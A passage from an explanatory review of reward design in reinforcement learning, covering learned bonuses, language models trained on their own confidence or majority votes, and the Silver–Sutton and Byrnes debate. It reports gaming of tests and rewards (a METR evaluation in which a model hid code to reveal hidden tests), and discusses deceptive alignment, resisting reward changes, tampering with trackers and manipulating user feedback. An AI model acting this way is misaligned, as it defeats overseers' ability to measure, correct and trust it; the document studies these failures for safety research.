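EIPO adjusts one number for the whole game, so it cannot weaken the bonus in one room without weakening it everywhere, and it cannot turn the bonus into a penalty. In the grid world with the misguided bonus of 50 for entering the middle square, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 could collect about 2,500 by entering that square every second step. To make the goal worth more, EIPO would have to weight the goal's reward of 100 more than 25 times as heavily as the bonus. That would also weaken every other part of the bonus, whereas BARFI only has to change the weight on the middle square.

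Adjusting only one number, α, also has advantages. EIPO doesn't need second derivatives or a converged policy, and it ran with the same initial α on 61 games. BARFI assumes that the learner converges after each change to the reward, which is harder to ensure with large networks, and Gupta and colleagues tested it on four tasks.

Both methods need the agent to find some objective reward. Until it does, EIPO's two policies earn the same objective reward, and BARFI has no gradient to follow. EIPO is better placed here because its bonus makes the agent look for reward. BARFI starts with a warm-up period in which the agent adds the hint to the objective reward. If a bad hint keeps the agent from finding any objective reward during that period, the episodes contain no evidence that the hint is bad.

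EIPO's gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with ICM and kept the same settings. They could not tell whether ICM is a worse bonus or EIPO's settings need to change with the bonus. They suggest that EIPO could also balance a designer's hints against the objective reward, but they tested it only with exploration bonuses. Neither they nor Gupta and colleagues compare the two methods on the same task.

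## Language models trained on their own confidence or agreement

EIPO and BARFI use the objective reward during training to limit or correct a bonus. Some researchers instead train language models only on a reward computed from the models' own output, and use correct answers only to measure the result. Like an exploration bonus that nobody checks against the objective return, such a reward can keep rising after it has stopped being useful. In most published experiments accuracy rose at first, and in many it fell when training continued.

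A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. For a maths question, the objective reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training on that reward requires knowing the correct answer to every training question, while training on the rewards in this section requires only the questions.

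### Certainty, low entropy and agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for its self-certainty. For an answer of L tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the reward is

R^I = (1/L) Σ_t [ −(1/V) Σ_j log(V · p_t(j)) ],

where p_t(j) is the probability that the model gives token j at step t. The part in square brackets is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model rules tokens out.

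Another reward favours low entropy, which means little uncertainty about the next token:

R^I = (1/L) Σ_t Σ_j p_t(j) · log p_t(j).

With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.51 and an entropy reward of −0.33. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61 and −0.06. The entropy reward cannot exceed 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use agreement instead. The model answers each question N times, and the most frequent final answer wins the vote. The reward is

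R^I = 1 if the final answer matches the winner, otherwise 0.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and rewards the model for agreement, measured as low entropy across the groups.

Most of these experiments use GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer is correct, the objective reward gives them all an advantage of zero, so it no longer changes the model on that question. Self-certainty almost always differs slightly between answers, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Two answers with certainties of 20 and 20.1 get the same advantages as two with certainties of 10 and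 20. GRPO therefore keeps training the model to be more certain even when it is always right.

### Accuracy before and after training

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows percentage accuracy on two maths tests and two programming tests.

| Test | Before | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Correct answers |
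|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| MATH500, competition maths | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, writing code | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 23.6 | 41.6 | 29.9 | 34.1 |

In maths, the model rewarded for agreeing with the majority vote did about as well as the model rewarded for correct answers, and the model rewarded for self-certainty came close. The self-certainty model improved the most in programming, although all three models had trained only on maths. The maths gains came very early. After ten updates, when a full pass through the training problems takes about 59, the self-certainty model already scored 81.1 and 61.8 per cent, slightly more than at the end of training.

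Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions, without the answers, and measured accuracy on the same questions. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives accuracy before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
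| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Part of these gains comes from learning to present an answer properly. Zhao and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent. Before training, it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from an entropy reward in several families of models and attributes some near-zero starting scores to poor instruction-following.

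Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 questions but 36.3 per cent of the middle ones, so the difficulty of the questions cannot have been its main problem. Training raised these figures to 71.2 and 76.3 per cent. The average length of its answers to the easiest questions fell from 2,339 tokens to 624.

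### A right answer with 60 or 40 per cent of the votes

Majority voting can only reward answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with one possible right answer and one possible wrong one. It gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time on question A and 40 per cent of the time on question B.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the effect of the vote. If p is the probability of the winning answer, a full round of training on that vote changes it to

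p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current version of the model. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by about 2.72. If the more common answer wins every vote, the percentages change as follows.

| Rounds | Agreement on both questions | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
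| 1 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 92 | 92 | 8 |
| 3 | 97 | 97 | 3 |

The internal reward is the same for both questions at every stage, so it does not show that accuracy on B is collapsing. A training program makes smaller updates than these full rounds, but in the same direction. The penalty slows the change but does not stop it, because each round starts from the latest version of the model.

Taking more samples would make the vote on B less accurate. The right answer wins about 29 per cent of the time with seven samples, but about 5 per cent with the 64 that Zuo and colleagues use. This is because a larger sample is more likely to pick out the model's most likely answer, which is wrong on B.

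If training affected each question separately, final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the right answer wins the first vote. With 70 per cent of questions like A and the rest like B, accuracy would rise from 54 to 70 per cent. With only 30 per cent like A, it would fall from 46 to 30 per cent.

He et al. prove that the model eventually always gives the answer that won the first vote, provided that the winner never changes and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition. He et al. also trained a model on 25 MATH questions, one at a time, rewarding it for the average log-probability of its tokens. On 22 questions, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. On two it changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and on one it changed from the right answer to a wrong one.

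Zuo and colleagues give another explanation for why voting can work on hard questions. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the rewards matched those that the correct answers would have given. Most of the model's answers were wrong and differed from one another, so they received a reward of 0 even when the majority answer was also wrong.

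That figure is a poor guide to the direction in which training pushes the model. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and has 17 per cent of the samples, the right answer has 5 per cent, and the rest are scattered. The reward is wrong for only 22 per cent of the samples. But only the most common answer earns a 1, so the update makes that wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely. The gains on AIME can be explained only if training on some questions improved the model's answers to others.

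### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers. Accuracy on three tests outside the training set roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed just as the agreement reward jumped. By then, the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. A model trained on correct answers kept improving.

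*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a Qwen2.5-3B model trained with majority voting on science questions for 846 updates. One question asks how to prepare a sugar solution, and the other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel. In both, the model works out the right answer but then gives 0 as its final answer. All its samples give 0, so they all match the majority and earn the full reward.

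Rewards for certainty and low entropy can also stop working. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models on MATH with these rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. The early gains came mainly from better instruction-following. Later, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction or a further step in the reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math kept improving, however. Instruction-tuned models, which already follow instructions well, gained little or got worse.

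Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy stayed near its peak for two passes through MATH with a self-certainty reward but declined with an entropy reward. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same dataset with 128 problems per update, so their results probably differ because of other training settings.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five internal rewards and tuned four settings, including the number of samples per question. Nearly every combination eventually lost accuracy, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

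How the models failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. The entropy rewards led to repetition, which makes the next token easy to predict. Accuracy declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to add a second, already solved problem to each answer, which raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model computed the reward. That is some evidence for letting the reward change with the model, although the longer runs by He and colleagues still ended in a decline.

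### How training on one question affects others

If a model were trained on each question separately, its accuracy could never exceed the share of questions on which its first vote was right. The Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model that Zuo and colleagues trained finished more than 20 percentage points above that level on AMC, whereas the models that collapsed fell far below it. All questions share the same model weights, so an update for one question also changes the answers to others.

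He and colleagues showed that training a model on its own votes can help even when the votes are wrong. They chose 32 questions on which nearly all the first votes went to a wrong answer and trained a model on those alone. The model never learned to solve them, but its accuracy on AIME and AMC improved.

The shared changes can become harmful when a model is trained on more questions. He et al. trained models for 600 updates on sets of between 32 and 16,384 questions. Training remained stable with 128 questions or fewer, but accuracy fell with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can become certain about a few questions through small, local changes, while training on a large set changes its behaviour more generally. By the end of the 600 updates, the model trained on 512 questions had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32.

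*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tests this idea more directly by removing the part of the updates that different questions have in common. The model didn't collapse until that part was restored. However, the study found that in a full network the instability can move to another shared pattern, and accuracy still suffers.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also examines whether the errors in the reward share a component across a batch of questions. If 100 questions each add an error of size 1 in a random direction, the average error has a size of about 0.1. If all the errors point the same way, for example towards answering 0, the average error has a size of 1.

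A drop in the quality of the votes can therefore cause further drops. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the share of correct votes declined steadily before accuracy collapsed. Training became stable when the researchers left out the wrong votes, but identifying them requires knowing the correct answers.

A small set of questions with known answers may be enough to avoid the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest measuring the model's accuracy on such a set regularly and stopping training when accuracy peaks. This amounts to a very simple outer loop that chooses among saved versions of the model by objective return.

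He et al. deliberately trained seven models with majority voting until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards were accurate, which took between 14 and 195 updates. The models that took more updates to reach this point tended to gain more from training on correct answers, so a short run of this kind can help a developer choose which model to train.

Other remedies change the internal reward without using correct answers. *RESTRAIN* penalises overconfident answers and questions on which the sampled answers agree too little. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses self-certainty only selectively. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool, which can overturn the vote for a wrong answer.

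He and colleagues tested a self-generated reward in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but take only simple arithmetic to check. The model judged its own solutions, and its judgements served as the reward. Around update 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking mistakes. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate continued to rise. The result suggests that a self-generated reward can remain useful for longer when checking is easier than solving.

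### Learned rewards that verified answers keep correcting

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes PRIME, in which a second model gives the language model a reward for each token. PRIME updates this reward model as the language model learns. The language model also receives a reward for its final answer, so the token rewards act as a learned reward bonus.

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) explains how judging a whole answer can produce rewards for individual steps. The reward model learns to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and its log-probabilities supply the rewards. An answer's log-probability is the sum of one term per token, so each term can serve as that token's reward.

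Other methods estimate the chance that an unfinished answer will turn out correct and reward steps that raise this estimate. For instance, a step that raises it from 0.3 to 0.5 could earn a bonus of 0.2. If the estimator stays fixed during training and its value counts as zero once the answer is complete, a bonus equal to the change in the estimate is potential-based with γ = 1, so it would leave the best policy unchanged even if the estimates were inaccurate.

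Researchers also use verified answers to train models to check answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a final answer is right, and finds that the model also gets better at judging individual steps. In *LASER*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe methods that teach a model to verify its own answers while it trains on verified ones.

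These methods train the reward or the checker to predict correctness, whereas LIRPG trains the reward to improve the policy. Better predictions do not guarantee a better policy, as Sorg found with evaluation functions for Othello.

A learned reward is likely to remain reliable for longer when verified answers keep correcting it. If the language model finds a way of writing that earns high token rewards but leads to wrong answers, the next update of the reward model can lower those rewards. This corrects only faults that the check on the final answer detects. Self-certainty and majority voting have no such correction.

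But the evidence on stability is limited and mostly indirect. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, training on correct answers remained stable while training on majority votes collapsed, but neither run had a learned token reward. Zuo and colleagues tried PRIME on MATH-500 using majority votes in place of verified answers. Accuracy followed almost the same course as with GRPO and PPO, so the learned token rewards made little visible difference. They didn't run PRIME with verified answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether verification would have made it more stable.

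Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler way to combine rewards for self-certainty and correct answers, with no learned reward. Weighting the two equally gave 63.2 per cent accuracy on MATH500, compared with 63.6 per cent for rewarding correct answers alone. One training pass rewarding self-certainty followed by one rewarding correct answers gave 67.2 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for two passes rewarding correct answers. That 2.8-point difference is 14 of 500 questions and could easily be due to chance.

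## When the objective reward misses the intended goal

When a developer trains a language model on verified maths answers, the objective reward nearly matches the intended goal. Most goals are harder to check. For example, a program can count the steps someone takes each day, but getting fitter involves more than steps, and the count may be wrong.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the danger with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and then loses his food and his daughter that way. The genie grants the wish exactly as stated, but the wish misstates what the king wants. An outer loop that scores by a faulty objective reward can fail in the same way, as the Gran Turismo example showed.

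### A reward that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human text, and they propose a way to keep the reward close to what people want.

Silver and Sutton start from a weakness in how developers train language models on human judgements. A rater approves or rejects a piece of health advice before anyone has tried it, so an agent that learns from such ratings cannot discover a strategy that works better than raters expect. Silver and Sutton therefore want grounded rewards, which measure what happened as a result of an action. A language tutor could learn from its student's exam results, and a materials scientist from the measured strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted instead of guessing from the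 recipe.

A single grounded signal would not let users steer the agent towards their own goals. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. If the first version gives steps a lot of weight and the user complains of exhaustion, the feedback can shift weight from steps to sleep.

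This is close to the optimal reward problem. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton describe human feedback as the agent's overall objective, which it maximises by constructing and pursuing an intrinsic reward. Feedback is then R^O, and the network's output is R^I. This lets a little feedback guide a lot of learning. A user who rates the assistant once a week gives 52 ratings a year, while a wristband that records heart rate every minute gives about 526,000 readings.

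Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. But they see a safety benefit in a reward that keeps changing. If an agent's goal was to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. People do the same for one another when they revise a target that someone has learned to game. Silver and Sutton add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to slow AI self-improvement because they take time to complete.

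### How much intended value the selection can lose

Even if the outer loop finds the internal reward that maximizes the objective return, the result can fall short of the intended goal. Under one assumption, this shortfall is bounded.

As before, J(R) is the expected objective return when R guides the agent. Let V(R) be the intended value of the same behaviour, on the same scale. Assume that J(R) and V(R) differ by at most e for every reward R in the candidate set. Let R̂ be the candidate with the highest J and R_V the candidate with the highest V. Then

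V(R̂) ≥ J(R̂) − e ≥ J(R_V) − e ≥ V(R_V) − 2e.

The first step holds because the objective return overstates the value of R̂ by at most e, the second because no candidate has a higher J than R̂, and the third because the objective return understates the value of R_V by at most e. The intended value of the selected reward is therefore at most 2e below that of the best candidate.

For example, suppose users rate an assistant from 0 to 100, and their ratings can be off by up to e = 5. An internal reward whose true value is 70 might get a rating of 65, and another whose true value is 60.1 might get 65.1. The outer loop then picks the second, even though its true value is 9.9 lower.

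If R^O is among the candidates, the bound gives V(R̂) ≥ V(R^O) − 2e. A learned bonus can therefore raise the objective return while lowering the intended value by up to 2e.

Rearranging the same steps gives a more exact limit:

V(R_V) − V(R̂) ≤ [J(R̂) − V(R̂)] − [J(R_V) − V(R_V)].

The loss is at most the objective return's overestimate of the selected reward minus its overestimate of the best reward. If a user rates everything ten points too high, these errors cancel and there is no loss, but a user who overrates only flattery can cause a large loss.

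The bound is weak in practice because the assumption has to hold for every policy that the candidate rewards can produce. Suppose an assistant's intended goal is for the user to walk more, and its objective reward is the count on a step tracker. Under each of 20 candidate rewards, the assistant encourages the user to walk, and the tracker is never wrong by more than 200 steps a day. The bound then limits the loss to 400 steps a day. Under a twenty-first candidate, the assistant gets the tracker attached to a paint shaker, an example from *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). The tracker then records 30,000 steps while the user takes none.

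The average error over all 21 candidates is still at most about 1,600 steps. But e is now 30,000, and the bound allows a loss of 60,000 steps, more than the user could walk. The outer loop selects the paint shaker because it has the highest score.

A wider search is more likely to include an internal reward that leads to tampering. If one in 1,000 does, a search of 16 candidates has a 1.6 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance rises to 33 per cent for 400 candidates, the most that Eureka tried on a task, and to almost 100 per cent for 10,000. A wider search may also find better ways of encouraging the user to walk, but it will not select them if a tampering candidate scores higher.

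Making the agent more capable has the same effect, even without new candidates. A reward for recorded steps might lead a weak agent to send reminders and a strong one to tamper with the tracker. So a designer who measured e with the weak agent can't assume it will be the same for the strong one.

The designer also can't measure e exactly, because nobody has a formula for V. The designer can ask people instead, but Mathewson points out that people disagree with one another and sometimes with what they thought the day before. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists the more general research question of how similar two goals must be for an agent that maximises one to do well on the other.

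### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents the goals their designers intend. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI systems will probably be such agents, but he expects their plan for the reward to fail.

In his fitness example, a sufficiently capable agent rewarded for the user's heart rate, sleep and steps could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise, drugging them to sleep and stopping them from switching the agent off. In another of his examples, an agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could earn or steal money in case it proves useful, or bribe whoever runs the final exam.

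In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that the agent should respond to people's signs of distress and happiness and change course when it starts to upset them. He says he does not claim to have the answers and that the idea needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the agent could manipulate this feedback by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing them so that they show more happiness and less distress.

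In his reading of the two-level design, which he acknowledges may be wrong, an inner program uses the user's feedback to choose the weights on perhaps 100 signals, such as body mass index or company profits. He calls the set of rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a better way of choosing the weights does not help if every combination makes a powerful agent dangerous.

The 2e bound does not address this objection. Even with e = 0, it guarantees only the best reward in the set, which may still be bad. But whether every reward in the set is dangerous depends on the agent. A weak fitness assistant can't force anyone to exercise, so the same set may contain many useful rewards for it. Byrnes's prediction is about agents far better at planning in the real world than today's, and no experiment has tested it.

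Byrnes considers several solutions. Rewarding the agent only for the next hour would remove much of the incentive to seize resources, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. More careful wording would not be enough either. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that reward hacking will return as a serious problem because designers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. This argument applies less directly to Silver and Sutton's network, which could learn from the user's words. Byrnes replies that a learned component would change the form of reward hacking but not prevent it.

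Byrnes also expects agents of this kind to be indifferent to people unless someone designs them to care. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream. Most people also feel some urge to do what others do, which he attributes to social drives in the brain's own reward function. Language models pick up considerate behaviour by imitating human text. An agent that learns almost entirely from its own rewards has neither social drives nor human text to imitate, so it may cooperate only when cooperation benefits it.

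This argument applies less to agents that start out as language models. Silver and Sutton allow for such agents, saying that an agent may use a language model's computations to choose its actions. Byrnes accepts that the friendliness of current language models is some evidence about those models, but he does not think it carries over to agents that get their goals from reinforcement learning.

### One set of results with two scores

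In some evaluations of language models, there is already a large gap between the score and what it should measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would run on its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

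| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon in hours | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | over 270 | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on by honest means. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The prompts and the wording of the tasks may also affect how often a model cheats.

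In this evaluation, METR did not test learned bonuses or search for an internal reward, and its results do not show which rewards led the model to cheat. They do show how much e can matter, because the same behaviour scores more than 20 times as high if the cheating is accepted. A developer who selected training rewards by the higher score would favour those that teach a model to cheat.

### Rewards that scoring cannot tell apart

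Selection can also go wrong when the objective reward is correct throughout training. For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of seven squares with food at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and when it reaches the food, it eats and then returns to the middle. The objective reward is 1 per meal. One candidate internal reward gives 1 for eating, and another gives 1 for each attempt to move right.

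An agent that plans well goes straight to the right with either reward and eats every third step. The objective returns are equal and would stay equal after another million steps of training. If the food then moves to the left-hand end, the agent rewarded for eating goes left and eats as often as before. The other agent walks to the right-hand wall and keeps pushing against it.

The result can be worse than a tie when the agent is bounded. Suppose the agent considers only its next move. With the reward for eating, it moves at random until it is next to the food and needs 19 steps per meal on average, but with the reward for moving right, it still needs only three. The outer loop therefore chooses the reward for moving right, which leaves the agent with nothing to eat when the food moves. A search for rewards that make up for an agent's limits will tend to find shortcuts like this, because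 they do this well in the training environment.

The usual remedy is to vary the training worlds. If the food is on the left in a tenth of them, the good planner eats a tenth less with the reward for moving right, so the designer can tell the two rewards apart by their scores. But the agent that considers only its next move still eats more with the reward for moving right, unless the food is on the left in over 84 per cent of them. For that agent, the designer would have to add a better candidate, such as a reward for moving towards the food.

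The same problem can arise when the reward is correct and only the policy is wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still jumped over obstacles competently, but they were pursuing something other than the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of training levels made this less common.

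Later researchers have tried to find the revealing levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares training on randomly chosen grid worlds with training on worlds where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that always goes right falls furthest short when the food is on the left, so the second method trains it on those worlds. This method was more robust in the experiments, but it did not always succeed, and it needs a generator that can produce such worlds.

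Sutton doubts that current training methods solve this problem. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems an agent has seen. If several solutions exist, nothing in the method favours the one that also works in new situations. When a network does generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept changing the design until it did.

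Moving the food is at least possible, but in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives an example in which no such change would help. The program can penalize a lie only when it detects one, so a penalty for lying is the same reward as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second sounds like a bad one. If a lie gains the agent 1, the penalty is 5 and the program detects one lie in ten, the average penalty per lie is 0.5, so the agent does better by lying.

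The designer can catch more lies by asking questions whose answers are known, as long as the agent cannot tell them from the rest. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and had substantial awareness of its situation. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour. It would become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since the drop could mean that they had become better at hiding it rather than more honest.

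### Goals that nobody wrote down

The reward for moving right is an explicit internal reward, so a designer can read it and see that it doesn't include food. Metoyer similarly saw in advance how an agent could exploit a reward for changing its needs. The CoinRun agents were rewarded for the coin, and whatever made them run right was somewhere in their networks' weights, not in a line of code that a designer could read.

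How well an explicit reward describes what an agent pursues depends on how the agent uses it. The foraging birds and the Atari planner compute their plans from R^I at every decision, so they pursue R^I, within the limits of their planning. A policy network uses R^I only during training, and it may have learned a rule that agreed with R^I only in the situations it met there.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger et al. (2019) consider networks that have learned to search for good actions by a criterion of their own. Training keeps such a network because it performs well, but its criterion may match the training objective only on the training data. They worry most about a network that has a different goal and behaves well in training to avoid being modified. An outer loop that compares objective returns would give that network the highest score.

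Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and that a trained agent need not want the reward itself. His argument gives some reason to doubt that the most extreme forms of reward hacking will occur. A fitness assistant that has earned reward only by encouraging walks has never been reinforced for tampering with the tracker. It would have to discover tampering by chance or work out that it would increase its reward.

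Byrnes considers agents that plan ahead and judge each plan by a learned value function, which predicts how much reward the plan will bring. Training keeps these predictions close to the actual reward in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones, where the predictions may be wrong. If the agent carries out a bad plan, the resulting reward corrects the value function for next time. That correction comes too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function.

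His clearest example is addiction. The brain's reward function would reward taking an addictive drug, yet many people avoid the drug because they do not want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change what their reward function rewards. This is admirable in a person, but a designer who relies on the reward function to control an agent would not want the agent to do the same.

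An explicit internal reward is therefore easier to examine than a trained network's goal. But when the agent learns a policy or a value function, the designer also has to test what the agent does in situations where plausible goals lead to different behaviour.

### Correcting the reward in time

Silver and Sutton's answer to most of these problems is that developers can change the reward when it goes wrong, so the first one doesn't have to be right. Developers already work this way. When the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles to collect points, its designers could change the reward or the course and train it again.

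Byrnes agrees that this works today and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee that its designers will switch it off or change it, because the agent can then plan to prevent this, perhaps by hiding its intentions until it has enough resources to resist. Developers might respond to early attempts at deception by training away the visible signs, and mistakenly believe they had solved the problem.

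An agent that judges the future by its current reward has a reason to resist changes to that reward. Suppose an assistant earns 10 a day from a reward for recorded steps, and the user is about to change the reward to favour sleep. After the change, the assistant's behaviour would earn only 2 a day by the old reward. Measured by the old reward, the assistant would earn 800 more over the next 100 days by preventing the change. An assistant that pursues the user's feedback directly has no reason to protect the old reward, but it has a reason to control what the user reports.

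An agent that does not foresee changes to its reward has no incentive to prevent them. The foraging bird with the recency bonus planned as if the current bonus would last forever, so it would never have planned to protect that bonus. Silver and Sutton's proposal is therefore most plausible for agents that cannot predict or influence the feedback process. But Silver and Sutton also want agents with world models that predict future rewards and future conversations with the user, and these abilities would make it possible to interfere with the feedback.

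Byrnes and Silver and Sutton agree more than the tone of Byrnes's reply suggests. Silver and Sutton say that misaligned rewards can "often" be corrected by trial and error, and that a safe transition needs further research. Byrnes's objection is mainly about mistakes that nobody gets a second chance to correct. Gradual correction works well for an exhausted user, whose next rating can change the reward, but poorly once an agent has taken control of the ratings. Silver and Sutton do not explain how their design would prevent an agent from taking control.

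Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and elsewhere he questions how far people should try to control what AI systems want. On a 2023 panel, according to SRI's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that people should not presume that AI with its own goals would be catastrophic, since humans with different goals manage to find common ground. When Patel suggested giving AI systems prosocial values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He said people should try to make the future good but recognise the limits of their control, and that any change should be voluntary.

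This position disputes part of the aim but does not answer the technical objection. If people do not agree on what they want, no single V exists for the objective reward to approximate. But nobody would say that a user who asks for help with fitness and ends up drugged has got what they wanted, and the change was not voluntary. Byrnes answers the comparison with human coexistence by citing the European settlement of the Americas. Trade would have benefited the Europeans, but they often gained more by killing or enslaving people and taking their land.

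Byrnes has no workable reward function to propose. He thinks one probably exists, because people can be highly capable and still care about others, but he says researchers should remain open to the possibility that no workable plan exists. He asks Silver and Sutton to publish pseudocode for their reward function so others can look for ways an agent might exploit it.
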